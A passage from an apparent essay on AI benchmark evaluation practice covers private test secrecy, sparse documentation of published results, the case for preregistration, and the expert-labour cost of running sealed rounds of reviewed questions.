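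Secrecy also delays outside criticism. Three experts reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task before its release, but the flaws remained. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a way for a third party to audit a private test without seeing it.

Declarations depend on teams being honest and thorough, and current reporting gives little reason for confidence. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration. Researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects, though they generally recommend it.

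Some economists object that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, since researchers can easily repeat an experiment until it gives the result they want. A dishonest team could still run its experiments before registering them, so the sealed shifts matter more than the declaration, which mainly helps readers interpret an honest team's results.

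Expert labour may be the largest cost. If three reviewers spend five minutes on each of 200 questions in 24 sealed shifts, the review takes 1,200 hours, and the questions count for only one round. OpenAI calls privately written tests resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. An organiser with only 300 hours should reduce the number of questions per shift before the number of shifts. Using 50 questions in each of 24 shifts would raise the margin of error on the sealed gain from about 7 points to about 8, while using 200 questions in each of 6 shifts would raise it to about 17. The first option still requires ideas for 18 more shifts, which reviewers' time cannot replace.
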